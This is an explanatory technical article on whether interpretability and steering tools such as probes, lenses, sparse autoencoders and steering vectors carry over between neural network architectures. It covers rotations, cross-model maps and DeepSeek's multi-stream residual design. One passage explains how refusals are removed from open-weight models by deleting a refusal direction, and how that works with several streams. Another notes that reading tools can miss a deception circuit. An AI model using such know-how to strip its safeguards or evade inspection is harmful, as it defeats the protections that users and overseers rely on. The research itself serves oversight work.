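# Whether interpretability and steering tools transfer across neural network architectures

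## The tools, and what it means for them to transfer

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Steering means changing those numbers while the network runs to change what it does. Researchers developed most of the current methods for both on transformers that generate text a word or part of a word at a time, and largely on the plainest of these. Many newer language models depart from the plain design. Whether the methods still work on these models matters for AI safety, because people often give access to a model's internals as a reason to expect that advanced AI can be controlled.

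### The dense transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. In a transformer these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes something and adds it on, so that across one layer

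$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector going into layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the sum of what attention and feed-forward contribute. (Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, which the shorthand leaves out.) This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

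Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical interpretability, write out both parts. Attention consists of many heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

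where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the values with those weights, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position $i$. The feed-forward part computes $W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(W_{\text{up}} h)$, with $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function. The entries of $\phi(W_{\text{up}} h)$ are the network's neurons.

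A transformer is dense when every token passes through all the weights of every layer. Each head and each feed-forward block adds its output to the token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all of these contributions. Most of the tools below rely on this.

### The tools and what each one needs

These tools all work on activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses an activation to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. For a yes-or-no property it computes $\hat y = g(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ is the activation and $g$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit $w$ and $b$, a researcher needs labelled examples and the model's activations on them at one fixed place in the network. A probe requires almost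 nothing else of an architecture, and the evidence it gives is correspondingly weak. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

A steering vector needs similar data. The researcher runs the model on prompts that bring out some behaviour and on matched prompts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{with}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{without}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

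Adding $\alpha v$ to the stream in later runs should push the model towards the behaviour, and a negative $\alpha$ should push it away. This requires a place where adding a vector affects later layers, and a behaviour that corresponds at least roughly to a direction.

Lenses turn an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The logit lens applies the unembedding early, computing $W_U h_\ell$ as if the model stopped at layer $\ell$. It requires no fitting, but it assumes that middle layers represent information in the same format as the final layer, which is often false. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset per layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, trained to bring the lens's next-token distribution close to the model's final one. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points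 out that a lens trained to match the final answer can hide the steps that led to it.

The Jacobian lens is the newest of the three. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how much each number in one vector moves when someone nudges each number in another. The lens uses the average Jacobian from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ to the stream at the final layer:

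$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding. The average is over positions $t$, positions $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Gurnee and colleagues average because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging leaves a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

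Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, gives an example from Qwen, an open-weight model family. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers; before that it shows noise, and after that it shows little except the upcoming output. The network must be differentiable from the chosen layer to the end, and its output must be vocabulary scores. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ also work as steering vectors, one per token.

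Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

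Training minimises $\lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Researchers hope each dictionary direction, or feature, matches a recognisable concept. An SAE needs many activations from one place in the network, and each layer usually needs a separate training run.

Activation patching tests causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say one sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, copies an internal activation $\tilde o$ from the second run over the matching activation $o$ in the first, and measures the change in some output $F$, such as the score of "Paris":

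$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde o) - F(o).$$

If patching an activation changes an output a lot, the activation matters for that output. Circuit analysis extends this test to a set of components and the connections between them. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the behaviour persists when the researcher cuts or patches every connection outside it. Both techniques assume that the network has separable parts and that the same part can be compared across both runs. Most circuit methods also explain only one generated token at a time.

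### Three kinds of transfer

Saying that a tool "transfers" to a new model can mean three things. In method transfer, the same procedure works once researchers refit the tool on the new model. In artefact transfer, an already fitted probe, vector or dictionary works on the new model, either unchanged or after a simple mapping. In finding transfer, a mechanism or regularity found in one model also appears in the new one.

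For example, researchers have found directions in the residual stream that steer chat models towards or away from refusing requests. Suppose a team computes such a vector in model A by taking a difference of means over 200 prompts. Model B has the same design and width but comes from a separate training run. Adding A's vector to B may well do nothing, since nothing in training ties the thousandth number in B's stream to the thousandth number in A's. If the team then repeats the calculation in B with the same 200 prompts and gets a vector that works, the method has transferred even though the artefact, A's vector, has not.

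The team's beliefs about A may still be false of B. Suppose one direction controls all of A's refusals, but B has a second mechanism that also produces refusals. Subtracting B's vector will then stop some refusals and leave others, so the claim that one direction controls refusal does not hold for B. Barez and colleagues warn that even within a single model, a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure that represents it.

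The team could also try to reuse the original vector by fitting a linear map from A's activations to B's on ordinary text and applying that map to the vector. This would still count as artefact transfer, because the team would not have to collect refusal data on B. The distinction matters in practice when the original data was expensive or when good labelled examples are hard to find, as with deception.

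### Refitting costs and silent failures

Method transfer is the weakest useful result, and its value depends on how hard the method is to refit, which may take an afternoon or require a project that nobody will fund before the model ships. Probes and steering vectors take little work once the labelled prompts exist. A Jacobian lens needs no labels but takes more computation. For Llama 70B, a Meta model whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, the lens has about 67 million entries for each of the 80 layers. Shortly after the method's release, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and asked outside contributors for lenses for bigger models and other families. SAEs take still more computation, and someone has to interpret the new features from scratch. Circuit discovery is the most demanding. Barez and colleagues report that it can require more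 computation than is practical for frontier models, in addition to the researchers' own time.

A tool can also stop working without anyone noticing. When a steering vector fails, the failure is usually visible because the model's behaviour does not change. Reading tools have no such built-in check. A probe returns a number for any vector of the right length, a lens returns a ranked list of words whether or not it can decode the activation's format, and an SAE always reports some active features. Barez and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, which they call proxy fidelity. An SAE or a similar stand-in can reproduce a model's activations while working differently inside, so it can contain features the model lacks and miss mechanisms the model has. If researchers search the stand-in for a deception circuit and find none, the model may still have one. The survey's remedies include comparison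 with random directions, repeated fits from different starting points, and causal interventions on the model itself. These controls matter more on an unfamiliar architecture than on a dense transformer, because no one yet knows what a normal reading looks like.

### The argument that depends on transfer

Optimists argue, roughly, that because developers can read and edit everything inside a neural network, they have an advantage over anyone managing a system that cannot be inspected. They also argue that this advantage will last until AI becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to reshape society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

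Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) was, as far as Belrose knew, the first written version of the case for access. Belrose, an interpretability researcher who led the work on the tuned lens, calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers have "full read-write access to their internals". By contrast, a human brain has some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of them. Parents and teachers have to rely on rewards and role models, and most children turn out reasonably well. Belrose argues that developers start from a much better position. Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control", where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

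Belrose's main example of a white-box method is gradient descent, the training procedure that computes how to change each weight to improve performance on a chosen measure. Gradient descent requires only that the network be differentiable, so developers can use it to train recurrent, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models as well as dense transformers. A change of architecture within that range leaves developers able to edit the weights but puts at risk their ability to understand what the weights do, and the argument was already weaker on that point. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a short reply to Belrose and Pope, objects that having the weights is very far from understanding them. It grants that having them is a reason for hope, but says the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. Slow progress also makes it harder to recover if a new architecture forces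 researchers to start over, since each lost year of work takes a year to replace.

The reset worry appears in *Management of substrate sensitive AI capabilities MoSSAIC 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that most interpretability work assumes "fixity of structure", meaning that AI's internal structure will stay stable enough as AI improves for today's techniques to remain relevant. When transformers replaced recurrent networks, for example, attention routed information in ways that existing tools were not designed for, and much of the earlier work lost value. Another drastic shift could do the same or, at worst, make current interpretability obsolete. The post adds that AI systems may soon design architectures themselves, without optimizing for whether people can understand them. It cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit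 on a reconfigurable chip. Some parts of the winning design looked removable on the wiring diagram because they had no connection to the path from input to output, yet the circuit failed without them. It relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components.

That example illustrates how a method that looks sound can mislead, but it is very different from language models. *MoSSAIC 2* also concedes that architectural shifts so far have been minor and that researchers have been able to rework their tools. It is best read as an argument that the stability premise needs defending, and it offers little evidence about how likely that premise is to fail.

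*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues the opposite. Its author expects sparse decomposition, the idea behind SAEs, to carry over even to AI quite unlike today's language models. A general system needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so few components should be active at once, and a few are easier to study than thousands. Different systems trained on the same world may also converge on similar representations, which would let researchers translate an unfamiliar model's activations into those of a familiar one. The author sees no comparable reason in principle for steering to transfer. The argument depends largely on the convergence claim, which is a hypothesis about findings and artefacts as much as about methods. The post also concerns a larger change than a new layer design, because it defines language-model AI by its training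 (pretraining on broad data, then fine-tuning or reinforcement learning). Under that definition, a recurrent model trained in the usual way still counts.

Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems in interpretability. They observe that the field's aims hardly depend on architecture, but its standard methods and best-known results come almost entirely from transformers that generate text in sequence. Circuit analysis is an exception, since it began in image-recognition networks. They ask whether the field's "concepts, tools, and findings" are specific to transformers or reflect general properties of neural computation. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and tests of circuits to recurrent or vision-language models, "with varying success". Most of these are cases of method transfer, in which researchers refit a known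 procedure to the new model. Barez and colleagues cite only initial results suggesting that several findings may be general, and they mention no probe or dictionary that was fitted on one architecture and then used on another. The question already applies to current systems, since many language models have replaced the standard feed-forward block with a mixture of experts.

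## The baseline: what carries over between two dense transformers

To tell whether a change of architecture caused a tool to fail, we need to know how well tools transfer between models with the same architecture. Even when two dense transformers differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights, a probe or SAE trained on one is usually useless on the other without modification.

### Same function, different coordinates

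Little in a transformer's design fixes which coordinate of the residual stream holds what. Take a trained model and any rotation matrix $Q$, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes into the stream by $Q$, and adjust every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream to $WQ^\top$. Each stream vector $h$ becomes $Qh$, and the reading matrix now computes

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh,$$

exactly as before. The usual rescaling before each layer does not interfere, because it depends on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. (Its learned gains, one per coordinate, have to be folded into the neighbouring weights first.) The altered model gives the same output on every text, yet almost every number in its stream has changed. Training from a random start can end at any of these equivalent versions. Neurons have less freedom: the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so one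 can reorder them but not blend them.

A stream with two coordinates is enough to show how a rotation breaks a probe. Suppose that in model A the first coordinate is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and the second is 1 for long statements and −1 for short ones. A truth probe for A is then $w = (1, 0)$, which classifies a statement as true if $w \cdot h$ is positive. Model B computes the same things, but its stream is rotated by a quarter turn, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$.

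| Statement | Activation in A | Probe's score in A | Activation in B | Same probe's score in B | Score after undoing the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| True, short | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| False, long | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| False, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

In B, the probe measures statement length. It labels every short statement true and is right half the time, but its output looks normal. Rotating B's activations back, or rotating the probe's direction to $(0, 1)$, restores the probe's accuracy. Finding the rotation requires running some sentences through both models, but no truth labels.

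### One SAE, nine training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether real training runs differ in this way. The main test used nine public copies of Pythia-70m that have the same design but come from separate training runs. Pythia-70m is a language model with 71 million parameters, six layers and a stream 512 numbers wide. McCann also trained a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters to check brackets.

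McCann trained SAEs on the Pythia models and compared their dictionaries. At the intermediate layers at least 99% of features had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Researchers often take figures like these as evidence that two models have learned the same features. McCann then ran one model's SAE on another model's activations and measured explained variance,

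$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$. Average scores ranged from 0.75 near the input down to −2.11, and were negative from the third layer on. The SAE did worse than a constant.

The repair was a single rotation per pair of models and per place in the network, fitted on one batch of text. If the rows of $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the two models' activations on the same tokens, the rotation is

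$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F,$$

the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. With the second model's activations rotated, the unchanged SAE scored 0.85 to 0.99. In the toy model it came within 0.025 of its score on its own model. The rotations are also about as large as chance would make them. Since $\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$ and a random rotation has a trace near zero, the expected distance from no rotation at all is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$; McCann measured 31.99.

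Those scores overstate the repair because reconstruction is a lenient test. In the toy model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 through the same SAE. A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Someone who had labelled the first model's features could not safely reuse the labels on the second.

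The 99% match is also hard to explain if one stream is a random rotation of the other, because the dictionary directions should then be rotated too. Among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to a given direction has a cosine of roughly 0.2, far below 0.9. Part of the match may come from how the SAEs were trained, for instance if they all started from the same random weights and changed little. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs with different seeds reconstruct well within tens of passes over the data, while their dictionaries still match no better than random ones.

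*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that vary between training runs rarely recur individually, but together they span nearly the same subspace in each run. A mismatch between two models' SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

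An SAE for one checkpoint can fail on another from the same training run. In Pythia, McCann found that one scored −0.86 on a different checkpoint and 0.73 after rotation, but tested only one pair of checkpoints at one layer. In the toy model, the runs behave almost identically, but a component's importance in one run only moderately predicts its importance in the others. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.69, even after a search for the best alignment of the weights.

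McCann recommends rotating steering vectors in the same way. The Pythia experiments show that unrotated vectors don't have the intended effect, but *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's post about the work, only predicts that rotating them will help and says the rotation account is untested on models with 10 billion or more parameters.

### Maps between model families

Models from different families usually have streams of different widths, so no rotation can link them directly. Researchers fit a more general linear map instead, and some have done so at much larger scale. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested all 110 ordered pairs. For each pair they fitted a map by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on unlabelled prompts. They carried over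 a refusal direction for steering, a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness, and a sentiment probe. They measured recovery,

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result without the tool and $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the target model's own version. ARC and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment probe (accuracy) |
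|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus unlabelled prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Target's own tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

Model family and size hardly mattered once the map between models was fitted on the right prompts. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the steering effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to fit the map. Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal steering.

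The prompts matter because a regression can only learn about directions in which its data vary. Let $X$ hold the source model's centred activations, one row per prompt, let $\lambda$ be the ridge penalty and $\delta$ the source tool. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

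$S_\lambda$ leaves a direction almost unchanged if the prompts vary strongly along it and shrinks it towards zero if they vary little. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the target's own tool satisfies $\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ on average over noise, where $\kappa \ge 1$ is a constant for that pair of models and that tool. Refusal directions with $c$ above 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those with $c$ below 0.8 recovered 4%. This also explains why maps in earlier reports failed outside the subject they were fitted on. A map fitted on one domain explained about half the variance there and did worse than a constant on the other eight.

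How much work transfer saves depends on the tool. It saved none for refusal, because the target's own refusal direction, built from the same 32 prompts, recovered 97%. That transfer is useful instead as evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms. Transferring the correctness direction saved labelling about 25 ARC questions. For deception, a map would still need prompts on which the models' activations vary in the relevant way, and those may be as hard to find as the labels. In a case closer to deception, Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed, who mapped a misalignment direction across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much.

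Probes seem to keep more of their performance than steering vectors when mapped from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps on neutral text between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A steering vector is a displacement, so they applied the forward map $M_{A\to B}$ to it. A probe turns an activation into a score, so they used the transpose of the reverse map, $w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$. (The two rules agree for a pure rotation, which is why the example above needed only one.) Mapped probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, and mapped steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance.

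In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), Puri, Berend and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt at transfer with SAEs. Their "Concept Atlas" is a labelled SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. They ran the same 500,000 text sequences through this model and a new one, kept each feature's strongest activation per sequence, and fitted a translation matrix between the two. A user can then pick an atlas feature such as "chess", translate it, and either search for the matching neurons in the new model or steer that model by adding the translated vector. With a Procrustes map, the search ranked the right neuron at or near the top for nearly all of 454 test features in Llama 3.1 8B. Plain linear regression did little better than chance. Armstrong and colleagues had good results with penalised regression, so plain regression may have failed here more because it overfitted than because it wasn't restricted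 to a rotation.

Other results were weaker. When Puri and colleagues ranked passages by a translated feature, average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, against 0.046 for random ranking. Such a feature can help locate a concept, but would be unreliable for flagging when the concept appears. Steering GPT-2 or a 3-billion-parameter Qwen achieved about a quarter of the possible increase in on-topic text, compared with 85% for steering several Llama layers at once.

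Complex tools may lose more than single directions when transferred between models. *VERS* (2026) describes a steering direction that shortens a model's reasoning. Mapped from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the direction worked in every larger Qwen3 tested, up to 235 billion parameters. *VERS* also describes a tool that puts an activation into words and rebuilds it from that description. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance on the small model, but only 33–39% when the tool was applied to two larger models through maps.

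### Do models converge?

Two conjectures underlie these attempts. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the stronger platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even across different architectures and kinds of data, because they all model the same world.

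Researchers have recently disputed what converges. Two models can be compared globally, by whether all the similarities between inputs agree, or locally, by whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects both kinds of score for the agreement expected by chance in networks of a given width and depth. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappears but the local agreement remains. The paper calls the weaker claim, that local neighbourhoods converge, the Aristotelian hypothesis.

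*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions. In its vision-language tests, models converge even globally on which inputs are related to each other, but much less on the exact distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction can remove a global trend because it acts on the best score over many layers, and treats global convergence as an open question.

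Directions that still work when carried from one model to another are better evidence that tools transfer than any similarity score. The 11 models studied by Armstrong and colleagues score 0.84 on a standard global similarity measure, against 0.01 when the inputs are shuffled, yet a map fitted on the wrong prompts carries almost nothing between them. The evidence here supports the universality hypothesis for simple directions such as refusal and sentiment, but it is thin for circuits, where McCann's toy result counts somewhat against the hypothesis.

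### What a new architecture can still break

Artefacts such as probes and SAEs don't carry over directly to a new model, even if its design is unchanged. A laboratory that trains a successor to its own dense transformer already has to refit them or fit a map between the two models. The main added risks of a new architecture are that the refitted tools won't work or that what researchers learned about older models won't hold for the new one. A new architecture might also make maps harder to fit, but that matters less as long as the tools can be refitted.

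Refitting does not always work among dense transformers either. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, a refusal direction built in the model itself worked in 10 of 11 models. The exception, Mistral-7B, refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. In Qwen2.5-72B, applying the direction a quarter or half of the way through the layers had no effect at any strength, but applying it three-quarters of the way through produced refusal every time. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the direction stopped the refusals but made every response repetitive. A researcher who saw any of these problems in a mixture-of-experts model might well have attributed it to the experts.

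## The residual stream, and models that split it into several

The tools described so far depend more on the residual stream, the fixed-width vector that every layer adds to, than on any other part of a transformer. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4, carry four such vectors per token and mix them from layer to layer, so it is no longer obvious where to attach a probe or add a steering vector. The equations suggest that most tools should still work with some adjustment, but researchers have tested few of them on these models.

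### One vector that every layer adds to

The additive update comes from image recognition, where Kaiming He and colleagues introduced it in 2015 with residual networks. It made very deep networks much easier to train, and transformers adopted it. Over all $L$ layers, the updates add up to

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this sum the basis for analysing language models. They treated the stream as a shared channel that each attention head reads from and adds to. Because all heads use the same coordinates, a researcher can multiply one head's write matrix by a later head's read matrix to check whether the later head picks up what the earlier one wrote. They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". These heads rely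 on an earlier head that copies information from the previous token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the analysis in terms of features, but the analysis still depends on the shared coordinates.

The other tools use the same sum. A logit lens can apply the final unembedding to a middle layer's vector because the final vector has the same width and equals the middle one plus the later layers' corrections. A steering vector added halfway through stays in the sum until the end unless a later layer cancels it. If researchers hold the final rescaling fixed, they can multiply each term by the unembedding to split a token's score into one contribution per layer, head or neuron. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual reason for training SAEs on the stream, which is that the stream at any layer encodes everything the model has computed about the current token so far.

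Recurrent language models use recurrence instead of attention to carry information between positions, and diffusion transformers produce their output by removing noise in steps. Both usually still have a stack of layers that add to a running vector, which is the main reason to expect interpretability and steering tools to transfer to them.

### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-Connections*, changed the stream itself. They wanted to escape a trade-off in ordinary residual networks, where some arrangements weaken the training signal that reaches early layers and others make the vectors in deep layers too alike. Their method keeps $n$ streams per token, which start as identical copies. If $X_\ell$ is the table with one stream of width $d$ in each row, the update is

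$$X_{\ell+1} = H_\ell X_\ell + w_\ell\, F_\ell(r_\ell^\top X_\ell),$$

where $\ell$ now counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The read map $r_\ell$ holds $n$ weights that combine the streams into one vector, the block's input. The write map $w_\ell$ holds $n$ weights that set how much of the block's output goes into each stream. The residual mixer $H_\ell$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that blends the existing streams. In most versions the model computes all three afresh for each token from the current streams. With $n = 1$ and all weights equal to one, this is an ordinary transformer.

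Free mixers can make training unstable because their effects multiply. If every row of every mixer summed to 1.1, a signal common to all streams would grow about 3,600-fold over 86 blocks. At the end of 2025, Zhenda Xie and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which allow only mixers with

$$H_\ell \mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1, \qquad \mathbf 1^\top H_\ell = \mathbf 1^\top, \qquad H_\ell \ge 0.$$

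Every row and column of the matrix sums to one, and no entry is negative. To get this, the model makes all entries positive and then repeatedly divides rows and columns by their sums, typically for 20 rounds. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, so the carried signal cannot grow without bound, however deep the network is.

DeepSeek then put mHC into its main models. Only the residual path gets wider, and each block still receives and returns a vector of the original width (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has four residual streams of 4,096 numbers each, while its blocks work with single vectors of 4,096.

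### What the equations imply for steering and attribution

The results in this subsection follow from the update rule. They are derivations, not experiments.

Mixers blend whole streams and never touch the coordinates within a stream. Follow the output of block $\ell$ to a later block $m$. It arrives as $c\,F_\ell$, where

$$c = r_m^\top H_{m-1} \cdots H_{\ell+1} w_\ell$$

is a single number. Hyper-connections therefore change how strongly one block's output reaches another, but not its direction. The matrix products that Elhage and colleagues used to connect heads remain valid up to this factor, although the factor differs between pairs of blocks and between tokens.

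If a researcher adds a steering vector $\alpha v$ to every stream, the next mixer turns the added part $\alpha \mathbf 1 v^\top$ into $\alpha H_\ell \mathbf 1 v^\top$, which equals $\alpha \mathbf 1 v^\top$ because the rows of $H_\ell$ sum to one. The vector therefore passes through every permitted mixer unchanged. If the researcher adds the vector to only one stream, the mixers spread it over the others. The columns also sum to one, so the total amount stays the same, but later blocks receive more or less of it depending on which streams they read.

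Take two streams and a mixer that keeps 80% of each stream and takes 20% from the other:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows how much of the steering vector each stream contains, and how much would reach a block that reads mostly from stream 1 (weights 0.9 and 0.1) or mostly from stream 2 (weights 0.1 and 0.9). Both methods add the same total.

| Where the vector goes | Mixers passed | In stream 1 | In stream 2 | Block reading mostly stream 1 | Block reading mostly stream 2 |
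|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally into both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally into both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All into stream 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| All into stream 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| All into stream 1 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.71 |

Adding the vector equally to all streams is thus the closest match to ordinary steering, though not an exact one. Read weights in mHC need not sum to one as they do in the table, so blocks may still receive the vector at different strengths. The model computes its maps from the streams, so adding a vector can also change how it mixes their original contents. Finally, the row sums are only approximately one because the number of normalisation rounds is limited.

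Attribution is simple if the model averages its streams after the last layer. Each mixer's columns sum to one, so mixing preserves the average, and block $\ell$ contributes exactly $\bar w_\ell F_\ell$ to the final vector, where $\bar w_\ell$ is the average of its write weights. If the model instead weights its streams unequally at the end, computing a block's contribution requires the full product of the mixers after it.

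Removing a direction is even easier. Many people disable refusals in open-weight models by deleting a refusal direction from everything the model writes into the stream. In a model with several streams, deleting it from the token embeddings and every block's output keeps it out of all of them, because mixing streams that lack the direction can't introduce it. This holds even for unconstrained mixers.

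Reading is less straightforward. If a property appears as $+1$ in one stream and $-1$ in another, a probe on the average of the two would not detect it, even though a block that reads mainly from one of them could use it. A researcher can instead fit the probe on all streams joined into one long vector, which requires more data, or on the combined vector that a particular block receives, which shows only what that block reads.

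### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

How much these differences matter depends on how a trained model uses its streams. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers (86 blocks). They ran 512 passages of web text through it and recorded the maps for every token.

Zhao and colleagues first measured how many streams each block uses. If $p_j$ is the share of a block's read or write weight that falls on stream $j$, the effective number of streams is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, which is 1 when a single stream has all the weight and 4 when the weight is spread evenly across four. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. A block can score about 2 and still use all four streams, since shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9. Keeping only the three largest weights for each token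 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 3%, while keeping only the two largest raised it by 12–14%. Restricting the write maps to two streams also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 96% to 58%.

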